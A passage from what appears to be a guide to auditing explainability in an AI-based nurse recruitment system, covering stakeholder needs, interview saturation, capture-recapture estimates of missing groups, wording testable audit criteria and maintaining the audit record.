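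The needs people voice can also reveal gaps in the catalogues. The nurse with the misread diploma wants grounds to contest the rejection, but there is no column for contesting a decision, and none of the 57 quality aspects covers it. The closest is decision justification, which covers whether a decision is justified but not what a person can do about it. The auditor should add a column whenever a voiced need doesn't fit, and then ask about that need in every other row.

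### Why an empty cell in the published table proves little

Langer and colleagues' table can be read as a grid of the same kind, with 41 of its 145 cells filled. Affected parties have only four filled cells, for fairness, informed consent, morality and security. An auditor might mistakenly copy the 104 empty cells into the hospital's grid as "none".

The table shows only which classes are most likely to have each desideratum, and some of the assignments rest on the researchers' common sense. An empty cell therefore means only that neither the publications nor the researchers linked that class to that desideratum.

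For example, the table assigns privacy to users and not to affected parties, based on four publications, none of which tested the claim. The assignment makes sense for a messaging app, whose users are also the people whose data it stores. Several of the people Droste and colleagues surveyed had this kind of privacy worry. But at the hospital, the recruiters are the users and the data belong mostly to the applicants. An auditor who followed the table would ask recruiters about privacy and leave out the applicants, who have a stronger claim to it and also have rights under the GDPR.

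The filled cells are weak evidence too. For 15 of the 29 desiderata, no source in the table tested whether explanations help. Trust has the most sources, but 67 of them assert that explanations help with it without testing the claim. Of the eleven that did test it, two found evidence that explanations help, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Although the table lists trust as a desideratum of users, the auditor still has to find out whether the hospital's recruiters want help with it and whether the factor list provides any.

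### One word for several needs

A grid can also look complete when it isn't, because one word covers two needs. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, warn that people on a project may use the same word for different concepts, or different words for the same concept, without realising it. For example, some developers use "usability" to mean long-term efficiency, while others use it to mean that a program is simple to use. Langer and colleagues suspect that their list has this problem, since they mostly kept the publications' terms.

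"Fairness" is the most important case at the hospital. The nurse wants to know whether the system would have treated the same application differently with a local diploma. An equality body wants to know how whole groups fare. Suppose the hospital invites 8% of the 400 applicants with foreign diplomas to an interview, but 20% of the other 3,600.

These needs call for different explanations. The nurse needs to see how the system read the diploma and what rank a correct reading would have produced. The equality body needs the invitation rates for both groups and the factors that account for the gap. Neither explanation would meet the other need. The system could also satisfy one kind of fairness and not the other. The invitation rates could be equal even though this nurse missed an interview because of a misread diploma. Or they could differ because fewer applicants from abroad have a required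 language certificate, although the system treats identical applications identically. If the auditor wrote only "fairness" in the grid, a good report on group rates might seem to satisfy both needs.

Privacy has the same problem. In *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) point out that it can concern disclosure of the model, of particular cases or of particular features. The vendor may object to disclosure of the model. An invited candidate may object if the hospital tells a rejected applicant how the two compared. The newly hired nurse objects to disclosure of features, because the career break is one of them.

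An entry should be split in two if an explanation could satisfy one reading of it but not the other. Obaidi and colleagues provide a more detailed check in their guideline for writing explainability requirements. Each requirement needs to specify who should get the explanation, in what context, in what form and in how much detail, and how to verify it. Two needs that differ on these points usually require separate entries.

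The auditor can merge two entries if the same explanation would satisfy both and the same test would show that it does. One recruiter may ask for "the reasons at a glance", which sounds like efficiency, and another for "something I can actually read", which sounds like usability. If three short factors in plain words would satisfy both recruiters, the auditor can merge the entries and keep both quotations.

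The auditor shouldn't merge two needs just because they are worded similarly. Langer and colleagues list confidence and trust separately, and describe trust as a matter of trusting to an appropriate degree. An explanation that makes recruiters surer of a wrong ranking would increase their confidence but leave their trust badly calibrated. The auditor also shouldn't merge needs across rows. Recruiters and rejected applicants may both need to see the original line of the CV next to the software's interpretation of it, but showing that recruiters understand the comparison doesn't show that applicants do.

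When in doubt, the auditor should split. An unnecessary split costs an extra test, whereas an unjustified merger can hide an unmet need.

Sorting needs is hard, even with written definitions. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026) gave each need four labels: its timing, any unexpected behaviour, any change to a feature, and the part of the system concerned. A question such as why an offline mode disappeared after an update involves several of these aspects, and a single category would lose some. Two people independently labelled 104 reviews with an early version of the scheme. They agreed on about three quarters of the individual labels, but on all four labels for only 35 reviews.

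In the larger collection of reviews used to develop the scheme, 36% of those that expressed any need expressed more than one. Interview answers probably combine needs at least as often. If an applicant says, "Last year they invited me, and this time I didn't even get a reason", the remark may contain one question about what has changed in the system and another about this year's result. The auditor should separate such remarks into individual needs before putting them in the grid, and have a colleague sort the same notes independently. Where the two disagree, they can go back to the recording or ask the applicant what the remark meant.

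## Estimating what the list still misses

A coverage grid with every cell filled can still lack a row or column nobody thought of. No method can prove that a list of groups or needs is complete, but an auditor can estimate how much is missing by checking how often new interviews reveal a group or need not yet listed, and how much two independently made lists overlap.

### When interviews stop bringing up new needs

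Saturation is the point at which further interviews add little or no new information. Researchers often claim it without showing that they reached it. Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, reviewed 214 studies from three health journals. They found limited justification for the number of interviews, mostly based on saturation or practical constraints.

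Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, propose a calculation that readers can check. It requires three choices:

- The base size is the number of interviews at the start. The distinct themes they contain serve as the yardstick.
- The run length is the number of consecutive interviews in which the researcher then counts new themes.
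- The new-information threshold is the share of new themes, relative to the base, at which the researcher stops.

Suppose the hospital's auditor interviews rejected applicants trained abroad, with a base of four interviews, a run of two and a threshold of 5%. The first four interviews produce 30 distinct needs. The fifth adds two and the sixth adds one, so the first run contains three new needs, or 10% of 30. Runs overlap, so the next one is the sixth and seventh interviews. The seventh adds nothing, which leaves one new need in the run, or 3.3%. The auditor can stop and report saturation at "5+2", meaning five interviews and two more that confirmed it.

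To find out how much such a rule misses, Guest and colleagues applied it to three finished studies. They drew 10,000 random samples of interviews from each study, put them in random order and noted where the rule would have stopped. They then compared the codes (labels for themes) found by that point with all the codes in the study. The table gives the typical results for different base sizes and run lengths, without the two or three interviews of the final run:

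| Study | Stopping at 5% or less | Stopping at no new codes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men, on seeking health care | 6–7 interviews, 78–83% of codes | 11–14 interviews, 87–90% |
| 48 mothers in the US, on medical risk and research in pregnancy | 6–8 interviews, 79–82% | 11–14 interviews, 87–89% |
| 60 women at higher risk of HIV, in Kenya and South Africa | 8–12 interviews, 62–71% | 12–16 interviews, 69–76% |

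The rule worked worst in the third study, which had the most varied participants. With a base of four and a run of two, one sample in twenty stopped with 45% of the codes or fewer. Nurses trained abroad come from many countries and health systems, so the auditor should expect results closer to the third row than to the first. The true percentages are probably somewhat lower, since even 60 interviews won't have revealed every code.

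The 5% threshold is also looser than it sounds. With 30 needs in the base, one new need per run is 3.3%, so the auditor could stop while every second interview was still revealing a new need. Guest and colleagues give an invented example in which the rule allows stopping after eight of 20 interviews. The last eight interviews still add four themes, without any run exceeding 5%. They acknowledge that meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee saturation, and rely on evidence that the most common themes turn up early.

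An auditor also cares about uncommon needs. If a share *p* of a group would mention a need, the chance that *n* randomly chosen members all fail to mention it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital's interview plan includes eight rejected applicants trained abroad. If half of all such applicants would mention a need, the chance of missing it is 0.4%. If only one in ten would mention it, perhaps because the software misreads only some diplomas, the chance is 43%, and reducing that to below 5% would take 29 interviews.

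It therefore makes sense to choose a run of three and a threshold of zero, and to apply the rule separately to each row of the grid. The auditor can also recalculate with the interviews in a different order, because one talkative applicant at the start can make later interviews seem to add little.

Understanding a need can take more interviews than identifying it. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a study in which nine interviews were enough to identify all the issues, but understanding their nuances took 16 to 24. The auditor may learn in the second interview that applicants want to know whether a person read their application. It may take many more interviews to discover that some applicants mean a person who opened the file, while others mean a person who could have overruled the ranking.

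### How many needs thirty interviews miss

Griffin and Hauser (1991), in *The Voice of the Customer*, estimated how many needs their interviews had missed. They interviewed 30 potential customers of coolers, picnic baskets and other things for carrying and storing food. Seven analysts read the transcripts, and their merged list contained 220 needs. Of these, 38 were each mentioned by only one customer, and another 43 by only two.

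The rare needs make an estimate possible, because if many needs came up only once or twice, others probably didn't come up at all. Griffin and Hauser assumed that each need has its own probability of coming up in an interview, and fitted a curve to the spread of these probabilities. From the curve, they calculated that 89.8% of all needs had come up in the 30 interviews, leaving about 25 that nobody mentioned.

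Griffin and Hauser suggest that finding 90–95% of needs takes 20 to 30 interviews. This is a little optimistic for their own study of coolers, where twenty interviews found over 90% of what thirty found, but only about 84% of all needs according to the fitted curve. A second study, on office equipment, gives more support to the top of the range. Its nine interviews and eight focus groups found an estimated 98% of needs. Griffin and Hauser think better interviewing might explain the difference, since the interviewers had learned to keep track of earlier answers and probe for new ones, but the difference might also come from the product.

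If applicants' needs followed the curve for coolers, eight interviews would find about 64% of them. Nobody knows whether they do, but the figure is a good reason not to treat eight interviews as thorough.

These numbers also apply to a single segment of customers. The hospital's grid has nine rows, so 20 interviews for each would come to 180, which is probably more than the auditor can do, since the plan has 40. A reasonable compromise is to add interviews for the rows where a missed need would do the most harm, such as applicants trained abroad, and to say in the audit report how few people were interviewed for the other rows.

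An auditor can overlook needs in the interviews already done, and more interviews won't fix that. In the cooler study, a single analyst found 54% of the needs in the transcripts on average, with a range of 45% to 68%. The expert in qualitative research was near the bottom of that range, and the engineering teams were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suspect that experts have fixed ideas of what counts as a need. At the hospital, a second reader who has worked as a nurse could add more needs to the list than several further interviews would.

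### Estimating the total from two lists

An auditor can use capture-recapture to estimate how many items the list still misses. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If they mark 50 fish, and a quarter of a later catch carries the mark, the 50 were probably about a quarter of the population, which makes roughly 200 fish. The auditor treats two independently made lists as the two catches, and the items on both lists as the marked fish caught again.

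Suppose two teams at the hospital list stakeholder groups without talking to each other. The first lists 18 groups and the second lists 15, with 12 on both lists, so together they have found 21. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15 groups, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the groups that exist, there are 18 / 0.8 = 22.5 in total.

For small numbers like these, a correction by the statistician Chapman works better:

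*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists, *m* is the number of shared items and *N* is the estimated total. For the hospital, the formula gives 19 × 16 / 13 − 1, or about 22. The teams have seen 21 groups, so about one is missing. Unlike the simple version, the formula still gives an answer when the lists share no items, because it never divides by zero.

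The estimate is only as good as the conditions behind it:

- Both teams search the same set of groups, and the set doesn't change in between.
- Finding a group doesn't depend on whether the other team found it.
- All groups are equally easy to find, although one team may be better at finding them than the other.
- Somebody can tell reliably which entries on the two lists are the same.

If some groups are easy to find and others hard, both teams will find the easy ones, so the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the teams look in different places, or if the person comparing the lists fails to recognise matches, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

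### How well the method has worked in software inspection

Software inspection offers a good test because several people separately check the same document for defects, and researchers sometimes know the true number. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections of a document with 30 defects under each of 48 sets of conditions. Of the six formulas they compared, Chapman's was the best for two inspectors. When the inspectors were good and every defect was easy to find, the typical estimate was exactly right.

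In one of the other conditions, a third of the defects were very hard to find. Two good inspectors would together find about 20 of the 30, and the typical estimate of the total was 22. The hospital's teams found 21 groups, with an estimated total of 22, so a true total of 30 could easily produce similar figures. When all the defects were hard to find, the same inspectors' typical estimate was eight.

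Results on real documents are no better. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the formulas on inspections of eight requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best formula had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *Evaluating the effect of the number of naturally occurring faults* also found that estimates tend to be too low but improve as the number of faults grows, and a list of 20 or so stakeholder groups is short by that standard.

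El-Emam and Laitenberger defend the two-inspector method by arguing that a project manager only has to decide whether to inspect again, which doesn't require an exact total. If the inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the formula estimates 24, the estimate is a fifth too low. But if the company is content to find 57% of defects, moving on is still correct. In their simulation, deciding by Chapman's formula worked better than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice.

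This defence is less convincing for an audit, where one missing group can turn a fail into a pass. An auditor can still take a large estimated gap as a reason to keep searching, but a small one isn't a reason to stop. There is also little practical experience to draw on. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most software engineering research evaluated the formulas, and that reports of their practical use were needed. These studies also counted defects, and nobody has shown that the formulas work the same way for stakeholder groups.

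### An estimate for one set of explanation needs

The comparison of elicitation methods at a German consulting company provides real lists of explanation needs. Klünder did not estimate how many needs existed in total, so this is a new calculation from the published counts. After participants had seen the taxonomy, the interviews had produced 133 distinct needs and the survey 364. The paper's diagram shows 25 needs that only these two methods found, and the totals imply one more that the focus groups also found. The interviews and survey therefore shared 26 needs and together found 471 different ones.

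Chapman's formula gives 134 × 365 / 27 − 1, or roughly 1,800 needs in all. If that were right, the interviews and the survey together would have missed about three quarters of them.

A personnel management program probably doesn't need 1,800 separate explanations. The estimate is probably this high mainly because people word their needs differently. One interviewee might ask how the program calculates remaining leave, while a survey respondent asks why the leave balance has changed, and the person sorting the needs has to decide whether these are one need or two. If a sorter had matched the same two lists more loosely and found 78 matches instead of 26, the estimate would fall to about 620.

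There may be no true number to estimate. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out that a complete list is possible only for things with a clear definition. Anyone can list all the member states of the United Nations, but not all of Einstein's hobbies, because it isn't clear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate counts. Finely worded needs have a similar problem. Stakeholder groups are somewhat more clearly defined, especially after the auditor has applied the working rule, so the formula suits them better.

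A second possible reason is that the methods draw out different kinds of need. Questions about the program's subject matter made up 41% of the needs from interviews and 28% of those from the survey. This difference would reduce the overlap, but it is too small to explain most of the result unless the methods also differed within these broad categories.

Other pairs of lists from the same study give very different totals. The interviews and focus groups shared three needs, which gives an estimate of about 940. The survey and focus groups also shared three, which gives about 2,550. With so few matches, one more or one fewer changes the estimate by hundreds.

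The lists still show that one method is a poor substitute for the other. Of the 133 needs from interviews, 107 were missing from the much longer survey list, and 55 would be missing even with the generous sorter's 78 matches. Before calculating any overlap, the hospital's auditor should merge entries by the same rule as in the coverage grid, because otherwise the formula mostly measures how finely people phrase their needs.

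### When everyone has the same blind spot

Capture-recapture can also make an incomplete list look complete. Suppose both of the hospital's teams consist of personnel staff, and each lists the same 14 groups. The formula gives 15 × 15 / 15 − 1 = 14, which suggests that no groups are missing. But the teams' agreement shows only that they think alike, and both have overlooked nurses trained abroad and people who never apply because software will rank them. *StakeNet*'s high recall has a similar weakness because it was measured against a reference list that came from people and records close to the project.

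Now suppose that an adviser who helps foreign nurses find work makes a third list of 12 groups, seven of which are among the first 14. The number of known groups rises to 19, and the formula, applied to the old list of 14 and the new one, estimates 23. The estimate has risen by nine because somebody with different experience joined in, although nothing at the hospital has changed. A jump like this is the clearest sign that the earlier agreement came from a shared blind spot.

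Saturation can mislead in the same way. If locally trained applicants stop mentioning new needs in interviews, that is no evidence about the needs of applicants trained abroad, who were not interviewed. Saturation also depends on the questions. If the auditor asks only about the rejection text, the answers will soon repeat, even though a question about the job advertisement might have revealed several new needs.

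The usual margin of error doesn't help with this, because it covers only chance variation in what the teams found. For the teams that listed 18 and 15 groups, it runs from 21 to about 25. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* tests a way to calculate margins that works fairly well when the two sources are moderately dependent, but two teams from the same department may be much more dependent than that.

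### Looking for what everyone missed

The best check is a second list from people whose backgrounds differ from the auditor's. For the hospital, they could be a nurse who trained abroad, someone from an advice centre and a lawyer who handles discrimination cases. They get the same description of the system and the same working rule as the auditor, but they don't see the auditor's list until they have finished their own. Someone from neither team then decides which entries match.

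People with different backgrounds tend to find different groups, which makes their lists overlap less and raises the estimate. This violates the formula's assumption that the lists are independent, but overestimating is safer than underestimating. The auditor may spend a few days searching for a group that doesn't exist, whereas with an estimate that is too low, the auditor could stop searching before anyone thinks of the nurse with the misread diploma.

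The auditor can also test the second team. Harlan Mills developed an early method of testing software in which artificial defects were planted in a program to see how many the testers found. Briand and colleagues report the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. The hospital's auditor can instead use real groups, by not telling the second team about a few that took effort to discover, such as the outside firm that helps with shortlists every summer. If the team finds one of four such groups, it has probably missed many others that were equally hard to find. Recruiters wouldn't be useful for this test because everybody finds them.

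After the second team has finished, the auditor can show the combined list to outsiders such as the nursing association, the works council and the equality body, and ask each to describe one real person it doesn't cover. This is better than asking "Is anything missing?", because the easy answer to that is no. The person they describe may already fit an existing row, which is quick to check. But the equality body might describe an applicant with a disability whose CV has an unusual layout that the software can't read, and the auditor would then have a new row to fill.

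The auditor should also look for counterexamples in the hospital's own files by drawing 50 rejected applications at random and checking whether the list covers everything each applicant might need to know. A single clear exception proves that the list is incomplete. If there are none, up to about 6% of rejected applicants could still have a need that the list lacks, at 95% confidence. At this hospital, that could be some 200 people a year. This estimate assumes that the auditor would recognise an unlisted need from the file alone, so it's worth phoning a few of the applicants.

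Random sampling finds rare problems slowly, so the auditor should add files where something is likely to have gone wrong. These include applications in which the CV-reading software left a field empty, applications that recruiters moved up or down by more than a hundred places, and every complaint from the past year. The misread diploma would turn up quickly among the empty fields. People who decided not to apply have no file, so the auditor has to look for counterexamples among them through further interviews.

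## Turning needs into audit criteria and keeping the record current

The hospital's auditor can't mark a remark such as "I'd like to know whether they even understood my diploma" as passed or failed. Before turning it into a testable criterion, the auditor has to decide whether the hospital should meet the need, and what to do if meeting it would harm someone else.

### Needs that the hospital may refuse

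According to Langer and colleagues, one can check whether a desideratum is justified by asking whether it is compatible with some, many or all established moral theories, or whether any law demands or prohibits it. For example, a driver may want an autonomous car to put the driver's own survival first in an accident, but quite possibly neither ethics nor law would support this.

Their milder example, the selection test that candidates could game if they knew how it was scored, is closer to the hospital case. The hospital could use the same argument against the nurse with the misread diploma, but it would be weak, because applicants can't get a nursing diploma just by learning that diplomas count, and the hospital can check the original before hiring anyone. The argument is stronger for a test with fixed questions, because publishing the answers would ruin the test. It also applies if the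 system rewards a phrase such as "patient-centred care", which every applicant could copy. But a factor so easy to fake is a poor basis for a ranking, and the hospital would do better to remove it than to keep it secret.

The auditor can often narrow a need instead of rejecting it. The nurse needs to know what the system recorded and how much difference that made. Disclosing this reveals far less than publishing all the weights before anyone applies. If the ranking in effect decides who is rejected, the GDPR also supports the narrower claim. The auditor might therefore accept the narrower claim, refuse to have all the weights published, and record both decisions.

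Some of the hospital's own wishes need the same scrutiny. Langer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which extra information about an automated selection system made it seem more transparent but also made people accept it less. Managers who want applicants to accept the ranking could treat this as a reason to explain less. The auditor should give that wish no weight if it depends on applicants not knowing how the system works.

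### When groups want different things

Recruiters and applicants may want different amounts of detail without being in conflict. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023) showed two job seekers, two recruiters and two company representatives three kinds of explanation from a system that matches people with vacancies. The job seekers wanted a short text with the most important facts at the top. The recruiters also preferred text but disagreed about its length, because a longer text would give them more arguments for persuading candidates and companies. The company representatives preferred a graph.

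Six people are too few to establish what whole groups want, and these job seekers were considering offers rather than rejections. Still, the hospital could easily repeat some of the problems they had. For example, the text contained ID numbers from a database the job seekers couldn't open, which only overwhelmed them.

Separate explanations give each group what it can use without compromise, but Schellingerhout and colleagues note that they make the system more complex. The alternative is to present one explanation in several ways, but some of its facts may have to be kept from one of the groups. Separate explanations also make it easier to hide something. If the hospital's recruiters read "no nursing diploma" while the applicant reads about better-matched candidates, only the recruiters are given the reason. The auditor should therefore check that all explanations of the same decision give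 the same main reason.

People in the same stakeholder group also disagree about what they need from an explanation, so *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) recommends interactive explanations. A rejection notice could start with three sentences and let the applicant open a longer version.

**Ranking by severity of harm** helps when one side has to lose something. Suppose a rejected applicant wants a comparison with the person who was hired, whose file includes a 14-month career break. The applicant would lose little by learning only how the system treated their own data, while the comparison could cause the new employee to lose much of their privacy. Similarly, with trade secrets, the vendor loses almost nothing if the nurse learns that the software found no diploma, but it might lose a lot if a competitor obtained the model.

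This method protects people with no influence over the hospital, because it doesn't depend on who complains loudest. But the auditor has to estimate the harms, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own. The auditor also doesn't make the final decision on trade secrets. Where someone has a right to information under the GDPR, an authority or a court must weigh the interests, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled out national laws that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A vendor's claim that something is a trade secret is therefore not enough reason to leave a need unmet. The vendor should have to identify the information and the damage disclosure would do.

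**Negotiation** lets the people concerned look for a solution themselves. They may find one the auditor hadn't considered, such as showing applicants the data fields so they can correct them before the system ranks anyone. The danger is that rejected applicants who hope to apply again would be bargaining with a possible employer.

One way to reduce this pressure is to ask people who have no stake in the result. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who met for five days. The jurors heard from experts and then chose between three imaginary systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than an expert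 but gave no explanation.

For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system. For recruitment, 20 chose the middle option, nine the most accurate system and seven the one with full explanations. Two thirds thought it very or fairly important for the individual to get an explanation of a recruitment decision. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle option for recruitment, while the Manchester jury split evenly between all three. A jury can give a decision more legitimacy, but a different jury might have decided differently.

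The researchers also set the accuracy levels so that jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation. The hospital's auditor should first check whether the hospital faces that choice, because telling the nurse what the software recorded doesn't make the ranking less accurate.

It seems best to try separate explanations first, since they often remove the conflict. If they don't, the auditor can rank the remaining claims by severity and use negotiation only where the harms are similar or the parties just have to agree on how to meet a need. Nobody should have to negotiate for information they are legally entitled to.

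### How to word a criterion

An audit criterion has to specify who needs the explanation, in what situation and form, and what test it must pass. Leue and colleagues' definition of an explanation suggests adding what is to be explained and the goal. They also distinguish stakeholders from addressees, the people who receive an explanation. For example, nurses trained abroad may stand to benefit when an equality body receives their invitation rates, but the equality body is the addressee, so the auditor tests whether its staff understand the figures.

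For the wording itself, Obaidi and colleagues offer a guideline with ten properties. They reviewed the literature, interviewed three developers and arrived at 21 candidate properties, which 20 practitioners then rated. The final ten overlap a good deal:

| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms that allow only one reading |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
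| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms |
| Verifiability | Give measurable criteria, such as times or percentages |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Put only one requirement in each statement |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and expand abbreviations |
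| Completeness | Name the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome |

Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of the ten properties, although the practitioners considered it one of the most important, because nobody can tell from the text alone whether a requirement matches what the stakeholder needs. An auditor could therefore write a criterion that has all ten properties and still tests for something no applicant wanted. The only protection is to keep the stakeholder's own words next to the criterion and, where possible, to ask that person whether the two match.

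The researchers also built a tool in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests improvements. Six practitioners, three of them requirements engineers, each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen developers then rated the requirements, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the two methods in how well the requirements were written or how much they would help with implementation.

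This is modest evidence that the tool saves time. Everyone worked by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice, and the statistical estimate is compatible with anything from a large saving to none. Even a real saving of 26 seconds on each of a hundred criteria comes to about 43 minutes, which is very little in an audit with weeks of interviews. The ratings don't show that the two sets were equally good, since 18 raters could easily miss a moderate difference. Because the participants used the guideline in both conditions, the experiment can't show whether the guideline itself helps. The auditor can still adopt it, because most of it is ordinary good practice and following it takes little effort.

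The two lowest-rated requirements written with the tool show that it can produce a neatly structured requirement for a need that nobody has thought through. One was for explanations that make a mathematics app "easier to understand", but it didn't specify which parts of the app were hard to understand or how anyone would check for improvement. The other was for error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list, which no explanation could provide because the app itself needs fixing. Newer models would probably write better drafts, but they still couldn't determine what a stakeholder meant by a vague request.

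### What a general scoresheet covers

An auditor can start from the scoresheet for explainable AI by Winikoff and colleagues, who found existing guidance too limited. For example, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions on explainability, and both are about users.

The scoresheet begins with access to the source code, the training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field. It then covers how reliable the explanations are and what anyone has done to ensure this. The next part is about general explanations of how the system works and how well, including its limitations. The last and longest part is about explanations of individual results: whether they adapt to the person, whether they indicate the system's confidence, and which questions they answer, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?".

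The items come mainly from the IEEE transparency standard, the bank of user questions that designers at IBM helped to build, and the interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that people move between roles. The scoresheet therefore covers users, certifiers and investigators fairly well. Job applicants had little influence on any of these sources, which may be why the scoresheet has no item on whether the person affected receives the explanation, understands it or can contest the decision.

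Because roles overlap, Winikoff and colleagues don't sort the items by stakeholder, but they tell assessors to identify the stakeholders and their goals first. Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it. For example, an agency that certifies household robots needs to know more than an elderly person who lives with one. If the hospital's auditor filled in a single sheet, they would tick "why?" because recruiters see the factors, even though applicants don't. Filling in one sheet for each row of the coverage grid is safer.

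The part on reliability includes a check that the auditor can use directly, which is to look for two cases with different results where the explanation mentions only things the cases have in common. Suppose two applications differ only in a career break, and one ranks 15th and the other 90th. If the factor list for the lower one includes only the diploma and years of experience, which both share, it has left out the real reason for the difference.

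So far, only its creators have used the scoresheet, on six systems that included ChatGPT as a travel adviser. ChatGPT answered many kinds of question, but there was no information on whether its explanations reflected the actual reasons. The sheet is therefore useful for showing that a system can offer many explanations that people shouldn't rely on. For the hospital, it works best as an inventory of what the system can explain, which the auditor then compares with what people need.

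### One need from the hospital as two criteria

The nurse's remark about the diploma contains two desiderata. The epistemic one is that the nurse can tell whether the system read the diploma correctly, and the substantial one is that the system does read it correctly. A single criterion for both would break the rule of singularity, and if it weren't met, the auditor couldn't tell whether the hospital should change the text or the software.

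The epistemic criterion might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who | Applicants for nursing posts whom the hospital rejects after a ranking |
| Situation | Reading the rejection alone, on a phone, while there is still time to object |
| Matter | Which nursing qualification the system recorded, and where the application would have ranked with a different one |
| Form | At most 120 words of plain language in the rejection itself, with a contact for corrections |
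| Goal | Noticing a mistake and contesting it |
| Test | At least 24 of 30 people pass the comprehension test, including at least 12 of the 15 who trained abroad |

For the test, the auditor recruits 30 nurses who have had an application rejected, half of them trained abroad. Each nurse reads the CVs and rejections of two invented applicants. The system recorded one applicant's diploma correctly and missed the other's. The nurses explain in their own words why each application failed, then say whether the system made a mistake and what the applicant could do about it. They pass if they find the mistake in the case with the missed diploma, don't find one in the other case, and know how to object.

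Asking people to answer in their own words makes the test harder to pass by luck. Schellingerhout and colleagues added such a question to their interview guide because some participants could pick out the most important factors without understanding how those factors related to each other.

People's answers about whether they found the text helpful could be badly misleading, although asking them would take less work. In an experiment that Schellingerhout describes, 30 participants chose the best match from a list, once with real explanations and once with random ones. Their opinions of the system barely differed, and they chose correctly less often with the real explanations. So even a nonsensical text might do well in a satisfaction survey. The hospital's auditor can guard against this by giving the current rejection text to a second group. That text is the same whether or not the system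 misread the diploma, so if the second group does nearly as well as the first, people must be working out the answer from the CVs.

The 80% pass mark is a judgement, and the auditor should set it before seeing any results. If 24 of 30 people pass, the true share could plausibly lie between about 61% and 92%, so a narrow pass is a good reason to test more people. Reading about an invented applicant differs from reading one's own rejection, so once the new text is in use, the auditor should phone a few real recipients and ask them the same questions.

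The substantial criterion is that the system records a foreign diploma as a nursing diploma whenever the national authority recognises it as one. To test this, somebody runs 100 CVs with such diplomas through the software and counts the errors. The test belongs in an accuracy audit, but the explainability auditor should pass the criterion on and record who accepted it.

Suppose the rejection text passes its test but the software misreads nine of the 100 diplomas. Applicants can now see the mistake, but the vendor still has to fix it. The epistemic criterion still applies after the fix, because the next update may introduce a different mistake.

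### What the audit record contains

The audit record contains the criteria, the results, and the decisions that led to them. Without those decisions, a later reader can't tell whether a stakeholder group is missing because it failed the relevance test or because nobody thought of it.

| Entry | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Groups considered, and how the auditor found them | Nurses who decided not to apply, through an adviser at a language school |
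| Groups excluded, and why | Temporary staffing agency: the ranking affects its business only slightly |
| Source of each need | Rejected applicant, interview 14, before any mention of software |
| Who spoke for whom | The nursing association described a pattern in foreign diplomas, and three of the eight applicants trained abroad confirmed it |
| Estimated gaps | Two teams listed 18 and 15 groups, for an estimated total of 22, but both teams were hospital staff |
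| Refused needs and conflicts | All the weights before applying: refused because of gaming, decided by the head of personnel, the nursing association disagreed |
| Criteria and results | Rejection text: 26 of 30 passed, with the version of each component and the date |

The record should have separate columns for the person who stated a need and the person who has it. Otherwise, a developer's guess about what an applicant needs may look a year later like something the applicant said. The auditor should keep names in a separate file, because the record contains remarks from people who may apply to the hospital again.

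Since the auditor will leave, somebody at the hospital has to own the record and have the authority to reopen it. These events should trigger a review:

- **A new use.** If the hospital starts to rank its own nurses for promotion, employees and the works council need different information from outside applicants. The auditor has to go back to the list of groups.
- **A new model.** After an update to the ranking model or the CV-reading software, the list of groups may still be right, but the tests are out of date. The hospital may never hear about updates to the CV-reading software unless its contract requires the vendor to report them.
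- **A new law.** When the AI Act's postponed duties start to apply in December 2027, several needs that are now optional will become legal requirements, so the hospital may have to reverse some refusals.
- **A complaint from someone who fits no row.** One complaint is enough, because it proves that the list is incomplete. The auditor should also look for other people in the same position.
- **A reason that no longer holds.** The insurer is off the list only as long as its policy doesn't depend on how recruiters use the ranking.

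A yearly review is worthwhile even if none of this happens, since people who can't tell that anything went wrong won't complain.

### How to spot a weak record

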